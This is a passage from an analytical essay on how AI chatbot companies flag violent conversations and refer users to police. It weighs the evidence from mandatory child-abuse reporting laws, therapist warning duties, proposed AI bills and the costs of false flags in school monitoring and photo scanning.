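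A higher base rate makes each referral more useful to the police, but about 1,000 harmless people are referred in either case. Lawful users can therefore bear a large and very uneven burden even when 89 percent of referrals are correct.

### What the published counts can check

OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of a little over 800 a year. If ChatGPT has at least 200 million users, OpenAI refers at most about four in every million of them a year. Even if every referral were wrong, that would be less than half the example's rate of ten harmless people per million.

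The same figure is evidence against a very high base rate. If 10,000 of every 100 million users were planners, ChatGPT would have at least 20,000 planners a year, and 800 correct referrals would cover only 4 percent of them. Either planners are much rarer than that, or OpenAI finds very few of them.

The count of referrals does not show how many were right. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not state how many led to arrests or charges, which countries' police received them, how many concerned a specific person, or how many users or conversations it had screened to find them.

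OpenAI claimed that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian government. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators got the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those dates put his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter it was reporting on. The other report was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, so OpenAI seems to count more than planned killings as violent plots.

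Anthropic's transparency hub gives no count of violence flags, human reviews or police referrals, and journalists have published only partial counts. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article that described the Florida case as at least the third Claude conversation to reach police since August.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for detecting child sexual abuse images. The company estimated that it would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). By that estimate, for every 100 images the old tool flagged, the new one flags 52 and finds about as much abuse. At most about 52 of the original 100 can therefore have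 been abusive, so at least 48 or so were wrong flags. A better classifier can evidently remove many wrong flags without missing more cases, which moving a threshold cannot do.

Companies that tested the new classifier reported different measures, none of which is a false positive rate. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is its precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which would equal precision only if the company banned every real offender and nobody else. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, which is the share of that material it caught.

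The 72 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for violence, where a flag depends on what someone intends. Abuse images also seem to be far more common than planned attacks. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 300 times its third-quarter pace of police referrals. Part of that gap exists because US law requires companies to report such images when they find them. But if the images really are more common, a classifier with the same error rates for both will be correct more often when it flags images than when it flags planned attacks.

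Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have published how many conversations its software flags for violence, how many of those its staff read, what share they clear, or how many bans follow. They are also not known to have published how many of the people they referred were planning violence, or how wrong flags are distributed across groups of users. Nobody has measured the base rate of users planning violence, and nobody could do so fully, because some planners give up without telling anyone.

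OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not said which figures it will include. The outcomes of police referrals would be among the easier figures to supply, at least where the police tell the company what they found.

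## What a legal duty to report does

American AI companies choose whether to tell the police about a user who writes about violence. Lawmakers could make these reports compulsory, as every American state did for suspected child abuse in the 1960s. Researchers have tested how that duty affected the number and quality of hotline reports.

A mandated reporter can face criminal charges for failing to report suspected abuse, but is immune from a lawsuit by the family for reporting in good faith, even if the suspicion proves wrong. A teacher with only a faint suspicion therefore has good reason to report it.

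An invented example shows how far a legal duty can lower the threshold for reporting. Suppose that making a report is one unit of trouble for a teacher, and that the penalty for not reporting a child who is being abused is 50 units. Reporting is then the safer choice for the teacher whenever the chance of abuse is above 2 percent. If legislators double the penalty, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Neither figure counts the harm to a wrongly reported family. If that harm were 10 units and the teacher gave it the same weight as their own trouble, the threshold under the original penalty would be about 18 percent.

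Fear of punishment only partly explains why professionals report parents. Kelley Fong, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, interviewed professionals who had made such reports, and almost all said they had done it to help the family, according to a 2022 investigation by ProPublica and NBC News. Someone who sees an investigation as help will see little harm in a mistaken report.

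### From doctors to every adult

In 1962 the pediatrician C. Henry Kempe described "the battered-child syndrome" and warned that physical abuse of children often went unreported. Within four years every state had some form of mandatory reporting. In 1974 Congress made such laws a condition of certain federal grants, although there was little research on their effects. States later extended the duty to more occupations, including dentists, animal control officers and computer technicians, and widened the definition of maltreatment to include neglect and emotional abuse. ProPublica counted at least 36 states that had added professions, requirements or penalties to their reporting laws in the decade before its investigation.

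Eighteen states went further and required every adult to report. These laws can only influence people who know about them. *A statewide study of the public's knowledge of child abuse reporting laws* (2016) surveyed 509 randomly chosen adults in one of these states and found that their understanding of the rules was mixed.

Professionals know they have a duty to report but may not know when it applies. The usual trigger is "reasonable suspicion", which Benjamin Levi, a Pennsylvania pediatrician who has designed training for mandated reporters, calls "a feeling". *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, including Levi, 2022) compared pediatricians in the United States, where the law obliges them to report, with pediatricians in Germany, where it does not. It concluded that inconsistencies in doctors' own judgments influenced reporting more than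 legislation did.

### States that oblige every adult

*Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared states where every adult must report suspected abuse with states where only certain professionals must. It used federal records on 204,414 children who were reported in 2013 as suspected victims of physical abuse alone and whose cases child protective services (CPS) investigated or assessed. It counted a report as confirmed if CPS found enough evidence to conclude or suspect abuse.

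| | Only professionals must report | Every adult must report |
|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 30 | 15 |
| Children reported | 120,791 | 83,623 |
| Share of reports from non-professionals | 14.0% | 19.5% |
| Share of reports confirmed | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| Chance that a non-professional's report is confirmed, after adjustment | 1 in 8 | Less than 1 in 15 |

The adjustment in the last row accounts for characteristics of the child and caregivers, such as the child's age and any known drug abuse or domestic violence. Relatives, neighbors and other non-professionals made a larger share of the reports in states with a universal duty, so the duty seems to have done what its supporters wanted. But their reports were much less likely to be confirmed than in other states. Professionals' reports were also less likely to be confirmed, though the gap was smaller.

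The two groups of states did not differ significantly in the rate of reports per child or the rate of confirmed abuse. If a universal duty to report led to the discovery of many more abused children, the rate of confirmed abuse should have been higher in the states with that duty.

The study has a serious weakness, which Ho and colleagues partly acknowledge. The records cover one year, so they cannot show what happened when a state changed its law. The share of reports confirmed also varies enormously between states for other reasons. Among states with a universal duty, New Hampshire confirmed 1.8 percent of reports and Utah 24.5 percent. Among the others, Kansas confirmed 4.5 percent and South Carolina 53.6 percent. The gap of two percentage points between the groups is tiny next to those ranges. The analysis also treated the children as separate observations, although children in the same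 state share its laws and habits, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is.

Two other studies broadly agree. *Does changing mandated reporting laws improve child maltreatment reporting* (Palusci, Vandervort and Lewis, 2016) compared large counties in 2000 and 2010. Counties in states that had changed their rules on whether clergy must report saw larger increases in total reports, but had fewer confirmed reports of physical abuse, sexual abuse and neglect. Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) examined records from 2019 and found no overall relationship between substantiation and three policies: universal reporting, anonymous reporting by professionals, and compulsory training.

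Child Trends, a research organization, also found that in states with these policies, reports of neglect alone were less likely to be substantiated than other reports. It concluded that the policies do not help people identify neglect. The finding does not show this, since neglect may be harder to prove in every state.

### Pennsylvania after 2014

Pennsylvania expanded its duty to report in 2014, which allows a comparison of reporting before and after. The state was responding to the case of Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach at Penn State University who was convicted in 2012 of sexually abusing boys over 15 years. University officials had known of allegations and had not reported them. The state extended the duty to nearly every adult who works or volunteers with children, broadened the definition of abuse, and raised the maximum penalty for failing to report to ten years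 in prison. Prosecutions are rare, but officials told ProPublica that the threat of prosecution makes professionals report more.

The hotline was unprepared. The state estimated that in early 2015 four in ten callers waited so long that they hung up. Haven Evans, who worked there that year, recalled that many mandated reporters admitted on the phone that they were calling because of the new penalties, and that others said they did not believe the child was in danger.

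ProPublica and NBC News compared the five years before the law took effect with the five years after. The number of children reported as possible victims of abuse or serious neglect rose by 72 percent, to nearly 200,000, and CPS substantiated allegations for about 6,000 more children. By these figures, CPS substantiated about one in 14 of the more than 80,000 additional cases, compared with about one in eight cases before the law.

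The result was worse for sexual abuse, the crime that prompted the law. The state investigated 42,366 children as possible victims, up from 29,766, but the number of substantiated victims stayed at about 10,400.

Reporting has stayed high since then. The 2010 and 2015 figures below come from News Aegis' *Questions remain about effectiveness of legal reforms following Sandusky sexual abuse scandal*, and the others come from the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services.

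| Year | Reports of suspected abuse | Share substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 24,615 | About 1 in 7 |
| 2015 | 40,590 | About 1 in 10 |
| 2024 | 41,070 | 11.6% |
| 2025 | 39,486 | 11.6% |

These figures leave out most of the calls. Pennsylvania handles less serious neglect on a separate track, which received 176,496 reports in 2024. Child Welfare Monitor notes that none of these reports enter the federal statistics. ProPublica found that caseworkers dismissed most of the lower-level neglect reports too.

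The share of substantiated reports may have fallen because the penalties encouraged people to report weaker suspicions. But in *Preventing Child Abuse*, Mical Raz, a physician and historian, cites research suggesting that overburdened agencies substantiate a smaller share of their cases. Some of the additional children may have been abused without an investigator having enough time to establish it. The wider definition of abuse would by itself have raised the share, because some of the 6,000 additional victims would not have counted as victims under the old law.

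Critics and defenders both cite the number of children who died or nearly died from abuse, which rose from 96 in 2014 to 194 in 2021. Some pediatricians and advocates suspect that the volume of reports hid the children in most danger. However, a state study reported by the Associated Press attributed part of the early rise to the new definition, and a state official pointed to the fentanyl epidemic. The number fell to 140 in 2025, while the duty was still in force and reports were still close to their 2015 level. These figures do not establish whether the law made children safer or less safe.

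### The children whom reports find

Todd Stephens, a Republican legislator who helped write the Pennsylvania reforms, sees the 6,000 additional children as proof that the law is working, since they might not have received help otherwise. Richard Wexler, whose advocacy group NCCPR wants fewer children removed from their families, replies that if the duty were abolished, anyone could still call the hotline and professionals would be free to use their judgment.

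The best evidence for Stephens's side comes from Canada, where the provinces introduced the duty to report between 1965 and 1981. *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?* (Tonmyr, Mathews and colleagues, 2018) used a survey of 18,561 Canadian-born adults. The survey asked whether they had been physically or sexually abused, or exposed to violence between their parents or other partners at home. It also asked whether, as children, they had ever spoken to someone from a child protection agency about difficulties at home.

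Among people who said they had been maltreated, 4.1 percent of those born in 1965 or earlier had spoken to an agency, compared with 15.3 percent of those born after their province introduced a duty to report. Among people who reported none of the three kinds of maltreatment, the share rose from 1.1 to 2.9 percent. The increase in percentage points was largest among those who had suffered all three kinds, from 16.6 to 47.8 percent.

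These percentages allow a rough estimate of precision, the share of contacts that involved maltreated children. About 32 percent of Canadian adults report at least one of the three kinds of maltreatment. If that percentage was the same in both generations, the agencies reached about 36 more maltreated children and 12 more children with no such history for every 1,000 people. Precision would have risen slightly, from about 64 to 71 percent. The real figures may be higher, because the survey did not ask about neglect or emotional abuse.

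Tonmyr and colleagues cannot separate the law's effect from other explanations. Canadians also became more willing to talk about abuse over those decades, agencies grew, and older respondents may have forgotten a visit. Still, the near-tripling of contact among the most severely abused children is hard to dismiss.

The Canadian and Pennsylvanian results can both be right, because they measure different changes. Canada introduced a duty where there had been none, and many obvious cases had presumably gone unreported. Pennsylvania already required teachers and doctors to report, so widening the law mostly added reporters with weaker evidence and encouraged existing ones to report weaker suspicions. Similarly, each time a company lowers a classifier's threshold, it flags more harmless people for every additional dangerous person it finds.

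In *Institutional Variation in Child Maltreatment Reporting*, Baron, Baum and colleagues (2026) also warn against cutting reports indiscriminately. They linked records from Michigan public schools to CPS reports from 2017 to 2024. In some schools almost no pupils were the subject of a report between kindergarten and fifth grade, and in others more than half were. Schools' own practices accounted for roughly 40 percent of this variation, which the researchers checked by following pupils who changed schools.

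They then separated each school's skill at recognizing high-risk children from its willingness to report. Skill explained more than twice as much of the variation as willingness did, and the schools that reported more tended to be more skilled. In simulations, policies that reduced reporting or equalized it across schools generally did more harm than good because more high-risk children went unreported, while better detection brought large gains.

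The simulation results depend on how much harm the model assigns to missing a child who needs help and to a needless investigation, and people who have been investigated may weigh those harms differently. But the result also counts against harsher penalties. The threat of prison makes a teacher more willing to call but doesn't help them tell a hungry child from a neglected one. Training might help, although Child Trends found no sign that compulsory training had improved accuracy.

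Despite the many studies, evidence that the duty causes anything is surprisingly thin. *Mandatory Reporting* (2026), a review in the journal *Child Maltreatment* of five decades of research, starts by noting that it is unclear whether anyone has produced causal evidence about the duty's effect on reporting.

### The move to narrow reporting

Some states have begun to discourage doubtful reports by banning anonymous ones. In the year after Arkansas's ban, reports to its hotline fell 10 percent, from 63,732 to 57,371. Reports fell 6 percent in Texas, whose ban began at about the same time, while the national total barely changed. New York's governor has signed a similar ban, which was due to take effect in the summer of 2026. Callers who give their names can still report in good faith without risking a lawsuit, but people who report out of spite can no longer do so anonymously. The totals don't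 show how many of the missing calls would have been spiteful and how many would have come from frightened relatives.

Other measures leave the duty in place. Agencies have rewritten their training to discourage reports that are really about poverty. Some states have opened "warmlines" for families who need help but are not suspected of abuse, and Philadelphia planned its own after teachers told the city they felt unable to help struggling families without risking prosecution. Hotline workers have also become stricter, screening in 47.1 percent of reports in 2024, down from 57.6 percent in 2017, according to the blog Child Welfare Monitor. The blog attributes much of this change to an ideology that underestimates maltreatment.

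Opinion on mandatory reporting can shift quickly, as it did in Massachusetts. In 2019 the state's legislature created a commission to study how best to expand mandatory reporting, and the commission worked toward that for two years. In April 2021 it heard four hours of testimony, mostly from people worried about the harms. In its final report two months later, the commission made no policy recommendations and called for more research.

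### People who stop confiding

A duty to report also affects people who haven't been reported, because they may tell doctors and teachers less. Fong interviewed dozens of poor mothers in Rhode Island and Connecticut, who described mandated reporters as "omnipresent". Some avoided applying for public assistance for fear of a call to child protective services.

In *Concealment and Constraint* (2019), based on 83 of the Rhode Island interviews, Fong found that mothers generally kept using medical and school services but hid their hardships and what went on at home. This may be worse for detection than it sounds, because the doctor still sees the mother and believes nothing is wrong. Hiding a problem also prevents her from getting help with it.

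April Lee, a mother of three in Philadelphia, confided in a doctor that she was struggling after a rape. Lee suspects that someone at the clinic then called the hotline, probably hoping that the city would help her. The city took her children into protective custody. She now advises other parents, and says that patients who tell a doctor they have relapsed into drug use can expect to be reported. David Oh, then a Philadelphia city councilman, said that parents in poorer Black neighborhoods hesitate to take a child to the hospital after the child falls off a bicycle.

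McTavish and colleagues (2017) reviewed 42 qualitative studies of mandated reporters and found negative experiences with reporting in 73 percent of the articles and positive ones in 14 percent. Some reporters described damage to their relationships with patients, and others described children who died after CPS had removed them from their families. The percentages do not show how often reports go badly, because people are more likely to recount disasters than routine successes. They found no studies that tested whether mandatory reporting works.

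The closest attempt to measure how lost confidences affect violence concerns psychotherapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California, told a therapist that he planned to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who held Poddar only briefly. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, and most states now recognize some version of that duty.

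States adopted these rules at different times and in different forms. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards used those differences to estimate the rules' effect on homicide, and found that making the warning mandatory increased homicides by about 5 percent. The proposed explanation is that patients with violent thoughts avoid therapy or keep those thoughts to themselves, and that some therapists avoid dangerous patients.

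The mechanism is plausible, but the estimated effect is probably too large. At 20,000 homicides a year, 5 percent would be 1,000 additional killings, all by people whom ordinary therapy would have stopped. Edwards's method compares states over time, so it works only if homicide rates in states with and without the duty would otherwise have followed similar trends. Many states adopted the duty during the 1980s and 1990s, when homicide rates rose and fell sharply for other reasons, such as the crack trade.

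Surveys do not seem to have shown directly whether fear of a police referral changes what people tell chatbots. Tran and colleagues (2025), cited by Cheon and colleagues, found that chatbot users' acceptance of disclosure to third parties depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A police referral normally meets neither condition.

Chatbot users can avoid scrutiny more easily than Fong's mothers can. A poor mother needs the hospital and cannot easily go elsewhere, while a chatbot user can move to another service or run an open model on a home computer, where no reviewer will read the conversation. People carefully planning an attack have the strongest reason to do so. In the invented example of 100 planners among 100 million users, 7.5 percent of the people referred to the police were planning an attack. If half the planners left and everybody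 else stayed, that share would drop to about 4 percent, and harmless users would be as likely to be referred as before.

### The existing duty on companies

American companies already have one duty to report what users do. Federal law requires an online provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC, which passes reports to the police. This applies even if nobody is in immediate danger. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, and raised the maximum fine for repeated failures by a large provider to $1 million.

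The law does not require providers to look for the material, partly because American courts can treat a search the government compels as a government search, which would normally need a warrant under the Constitution. Large companies scan uploads anyway. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, though part of the drop came from companies grouping related incidents into single reports.

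*How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a 2024 Stanford University study by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, found that police were overwhelmed by the volume of reports and struggled to tell which would lead them to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic information about the user or the file. Some concerned memes that people had shared widely as a joke or out of outrage, and companies often failed to label them as memes. If a company did not say that an employee had looked at the file, NCMEC and the police might need a warrant to open it.

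Companies face an incentive similar to a Pennsylvania teacher's. The law punishes them for failing to report, but a thin or useless report has almost no consequences for them. A law requiring companies to report *dangerous users* would probably produce even weaker reports, because police cannot examine an intention the way they can examine a file.

### Proposals for AI companies

Recent proposals mostly don't require a call to the police. California's AB 1988 would apply to companion chatbots, which state law defines broadly enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) describes what a chatbot's operator would have to do under the version before the committee on 16 April.

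The operator would have to monitor conversations for a "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. It would have to consider context, not just match keywords. After the first such statement, the chatbot would warn the user and give the number of a crisis line. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would stop responding until an employee or agent of the operator had reviewed the statement, decided what to do and recorded why. The operator could not describe the pause as a punishment.

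Each operator would publish its own policy, which might include closing the account or notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities", so calling the police would remain optional. Every year from 2028, operators would also report to the state on the pauses, which could provide some of the missing figures on how often chatbots interrupt people.

The bill's definition would cover many lawful users. A man who types that he is going to kill his boss has at least expressed a desire to, and if he repeats it the next evening, his access to the chatbot is paused until someone reviews the conversation. For most people that would be a nuisance. A user could sue an operator for failing to follow the required procedure, but the bill sets no penalty for pausing someone who didn't mean it, so a cautious company would pause users in doubtful cases.

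In April, the bill was due to go to the Health Committee next. California's two-year legislative session has since ended, so unless the bill became law this year, a legislator would have to introduce it again.

A second California bill, SB 1119, which the state senate passed 39 to 0, would require a company to alert a parent within 12 hours if a child's linked account showed a substantial risk of certain serious harms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the 25 June version, which included fines of up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The fines and short deadline would give reviewers little reason to wait when unsure. A wrong alert would bring a worried parent rather than a police officer, which is much less serious for most teenagers.

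Canada's Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Act and an accompanying commission. Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reported in June that the government's AI legislation included crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, and that safety advocates wanted more. A crisis protocol can range from showing a helpline number to calling the police, so the effect on wrongly flagged users depends on what the protocol requires.

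In October the justice minister tabled a statement on the rights that the bill might affect. The statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable searches, freedom of expression and the right to liberty. It defines a law as overbroad if it captures some conduct unrelated to its purpose. A rule that led police to visit crime novelists might well be overbroad. Threats of violence are not protected as expression, but it is unclear how a Canadian court would treat an angry sentence that someone typed to a machine and never meant a person to read.

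Some American lawyers would adapt the Tarasoff rule instead. Cheon and colleagues describe a proposal by Lior (2026) for a narrow duty, which courts would apply case by case. *Should AI be legally mandated to report violent threats?* (News Arena, 2026), an essay first published in The Conversation, argues for a duty that begins only after a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case. The duty would focus at first on the most serious and credible threats. The essay points out that AI companies have weaker confidentiality obligations than therapists, which makes a duty to act easier to justify.

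The same essay acknowledges that even trained clinicians predict violence poorly and that companies' reviewers are not clinicians. It also notes that many users who write about violence never name a target. If the duty applied only when a victim could be identified, as some California rules for therapists do, it would exclude many vague rants and most fiction. It would still cover the man who threatened his boss, because his employer is easy to identify. OpenAI's current test for calling the police is broader, because it can be met without a named target.

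The essay also raises the problem that a company might monitor less if its duty depends on what it knows, reasoning that it cannot be liable for threats it never saw. Unlike teachers, who cannot avoid their duty by refusing to look at their pupils, an AI company can switch off a classifier or raise its threshold without users noticing. Legislators could prevent this by requiring companies to monitor, as AB 1988 would. If they also required police referrals, defendants could argue in court that the company had searched their conversations on the government's behalf.

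## What a wrong flag costs the person flagged

Under the California bills, a flag would lead to a pause or a message to a parent, while OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes call the police. The invented example assumed that a wrong police referral was a hundred times as bad for a harmless user as having a stranger read their chats. Child protection, school monitoring and the scanning of family photographs offer some evidence of the actual harm.

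A flag can cost someone four things:

- Intrusion: a stranger reads private messages or looks through the family's home.
- Consequences: the authorities act on the suspicion by removing a child, arresting someone or sending them for a psychiatric examination.
- A record: the suspicion stays on file after someone has dismissed it.
- Loss of service: the person loses an account and whatever was in it.

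### What an investigation is like

Kelley Fong, the sociologist who interviewed poor mothers about mandated reporters, also watched CPS at work in Connecticut. *Getting Eyes in the Home* combines these observations with interviews of mothers under investigation, investigators, and the professionals who call them in. An investigation usually takes several home visits and covers many areas of personal life. A report that a child keeps missing school can lead to questions about the mother's mental health, her partner and her drinking.

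The law review article *Family Policing and the Fourth Amendment* estimates that child protective services (CPS) agencies conduct more than one million home searches a year, and says that most investigations end without court review. Agents often have no court order, and the orders they do get can fall short of a valid search warrant, according to *The Empty Promise of the Fourth Amendment in the Family Regulation System* (2023). Parents can usually refuse entry, but a mother who knows that CPS took her cousin's children is unlikely to feel free to refuse.

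Many professionals who call child protective services (CPS) want help for a struggling family. In *The Tool We Have*, Fong compares using CPS this way to sending armed police to deal with homelessness, mental illness and addiction. Mothers stayed apprehensive after CPS closed their cases, and some kept their distance from the services that had reported them.

In *‘No matter what I do, I’m not in control’* (UC Irvine, 2023), an extract from Fong's book on Child Protective Services, Fong acknowledges that many of these parents face serious adversity and cannot always meet their children's needs, but objects that they have too little say in what happens next. Field research like this shows how an investigation affects the people involved, but it cannot show how many families suffer lasting harm.

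### How economists measure the effect of removal

Removing a child is the most serious thing CPS commonly does, and its effect is hard to measure. Children who have been in foster care tend to do badly later, but CPS removes children from the most troubled homes, and many of them would have done badly anyway. The effects of milder contact are also hard to measure. *Child Protective Services Contact Linked to Higher Absenteeism, Study Finds*, by Narang, describes research from 2026 in which students who had contact with CPS by age 15 were more likely to miss school, through both illness and truancy. The researchers did not establish why. Poverty or a parent's illness could cause both the contact and the absences.

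Economists get around this by comparing investigators. In many agencies each new case goes to the next investigator in line, so strict and lenient investigators see similar families. The strict ones remove more children. If the children they investigate fare differently from those lenient investigators see, removal is the likely reason.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two investigators each handle 1,000 children. The lenient one removes 20 and the strict one removes 50. Years later, police have arrested 200 of the first group and 206 of the second.

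effect of removal = difference in later outcomes ÷ difference in removal rates = (20.6% − 20.0%) ÷ (5% − 2%) = 0.2

Removal therefore raised the chance of arrest by 20 percentage points for the 30 or so children whom the strict investigator would remove and the lenient one would leave at home. Economists call these children marginal. The calculation does not measure the effect on the 20 whom both investigators would remove or the 950 whom neither would.

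The method also assumes that strictness affects children only through removal. If the strict investigator also sends more parents to drug treatment, the estimated effect of removal wrongly includes the effects of treatment. The method further assumes that the strict investigator would remove every child whom the lenient one would.

### Why the removal studies disagree

The economist Joseph Doyle applied this method to Illinois in a 2007 paper. Marginal children tended to have better outcomes in juvenile delinquency, teenage motherhood and employment if they stayed at home, and the advantage was clearest for older children. The estimated effects were so large that Doyle advised caution in interpreting them. In a 2008 paper, he found that removal made marginal children two to three times as likely to enter the criminal justice system as adults.

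In 2022, Max Gross and Jason Baron found the opposite in Michigan, where removal reduced further maltreatment of marginal children and improved their school results. The gains appeared after the children had left foster care, when most were back with their parents, which suggests that the parents had dealt with some of their problems. In a companion paper, Baron and Gross found that removal also reduced the children's crime in adulthood.

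Other recent studies also have mixed results. In Rhode Island, Anthony Bald and colleagues found that removal before the age of six raised girls' test scores and had no detectable effect on boys. Ronja Helénsdotter's 2024 study of Sweden found that removal increased children's risk of dying.

The findings differ partly because the studies measure different outcomes. A child could get better test scores and still be more likely to become a teenage mother. But the findings from Illinois and Michigan also differ on adult crime, so the choice of outcome can't fully explain the disagreement. Removal itself may differ by place, since children in Illinois tended to stay in foster care much longer. The children whose removal was a close call may differ too. If an agency removes children only in extreme cases, its close calls are more serious, and removal is more likely to help.

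None of these studies estimates what removal does to a child whose parents did nothing wrong. Marginal children are those about whom investigators would disagree, and many of their homes presumably had real problems. If the Michigan gains came from parents fixing those problems, a family without such problems had nothing to gain. Removal from such a family is probably worse for the child than the Michigan average suggests.

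### An investigation that finds nothing

A harmless family that is reported is much more likely to be investigated than to have a child removed, but economists know far less about the effects of an investigation. The removal studies can't measure those effects because every family in their data got a visit, whether from a strict investigator or a lenient one. Measuring them would require a group of reported families in which something close to chance decided who got a visit.

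*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which teams deciding which hotline reports to investigate could consult a risk score for some families but not others. Access to the score cut children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent. With the score, teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall.

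This is good evidence that well-aimed investigations protect children. It doesn't show what a needless investigation does to a family, because the trial compared two ways of choosing families, and both groups included needless visits. A needless visit could also take the place of a visit to a child in danger, since the agency investigated about 30 percent of reports and lacked the staff to visit everyone. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California, from 2014 to 2019, most children whom CPS confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that it did not investigate.

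About 70 percent of the cases in the trial involved a family with earlier CPS history. Teams looked up that history while discussing each new report, and the risk score was also calculated from past child welfare records. A false report that a neighbor made five years ago may therefore affect how a team judges the next report in two ways, through the file and through the score.

### Alerts from school software

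Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. This resembles the scanning of chatbot conversations because software checks writing that its author thought was private, an adult reviews the alerts, and the police sometimes get involved.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother and the family's lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell without being able to speak to her parents. A court put her under house arrest for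 eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and had a psychologist evaluate her.

Given the teasing around the message, flagging it looks like an intent error. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little time to consider what the girl meant. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and that this should have been "a teachable moment". Her mother said that two years later the girl was still terrified of running into one of the officers.

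Lurye reports figures on how often alerts occur and what follows in the Lawrence and Polk County school districts. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, part of an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, gives such figures for Vancouver.

| District | Period | Alerts | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 caused by homework |
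| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 to the school safety program | 72 cases of involuntary hospitalization |
| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | About 10 percent of all students, and about one in four at an arts school |

Of the evidence here, the Lawrence figures come closest to measuring precision. Roughly 800 alerts in ten months turned out to be about nothing. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also flagged a photography class's pictures as possible nudity and deleted them from the students' Google accounts. Students who had kept copies could prove the pictures were innocent, but the others had lost both their work and the evidence. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Its officials also say the software has caught dozens of imminent threats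 of suicide or violence.

In Polk County, about one alert in seven led to hospitalization under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities send people for a psychiatric examination against their will if they seem dangerous to themselves or others. The figures don't show how many of the 72 children were in danger, and some may be alive because of an alert. But hospitalization is a severe consequence for a child who was not in danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the examination as traumatic. Cheon and colleagues cite research warning that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can also lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary hospitalization.

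In one of Lurye's cases, the company itself reported the user to the authorities, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A teenage girl in Florida made a joke about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected it, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. The outcome of her case is unknown.

### Photographs taken for a doctor

In February 2021 a San Francisco father, identified in news reports only as Mark, photographed an infection on his small son's genitals for a medical consultation. Google's software flagged the images as possible child abuse, and the company closed his account. Mark lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photographs, including pictures of his son's first years, as well as his Google phone plan, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. Google rejected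 his appeal within days without further explanation, according to the New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022).

According to the copy of the story in the AI Incident Database, Mark did not know that the San Francisco police had begun to investigate him or that Google's reviewers had also flagged one of his videos. The police used warrants to obtain his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator tried to contact him, but neither his phone number nor his email address worked. After almost ten months the police concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still did not give his account back.

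Losing service made the investigation worse for Mark, because the company that raised the suspicion had also shut off the phone numbers and email addresses he could have used to respond. The police cleared him, but he still had no account, and officers had already examined his private life.

The day after Mark's troubles began, the same thing happened to Cassio, a father in Houston who had taken photographs at a pediatrician's request. He was buying a house at the time, and when he asked his mortgage broker to use a new email address, the broker became suspicious and Cassio's real estate agent had to vouch for him.

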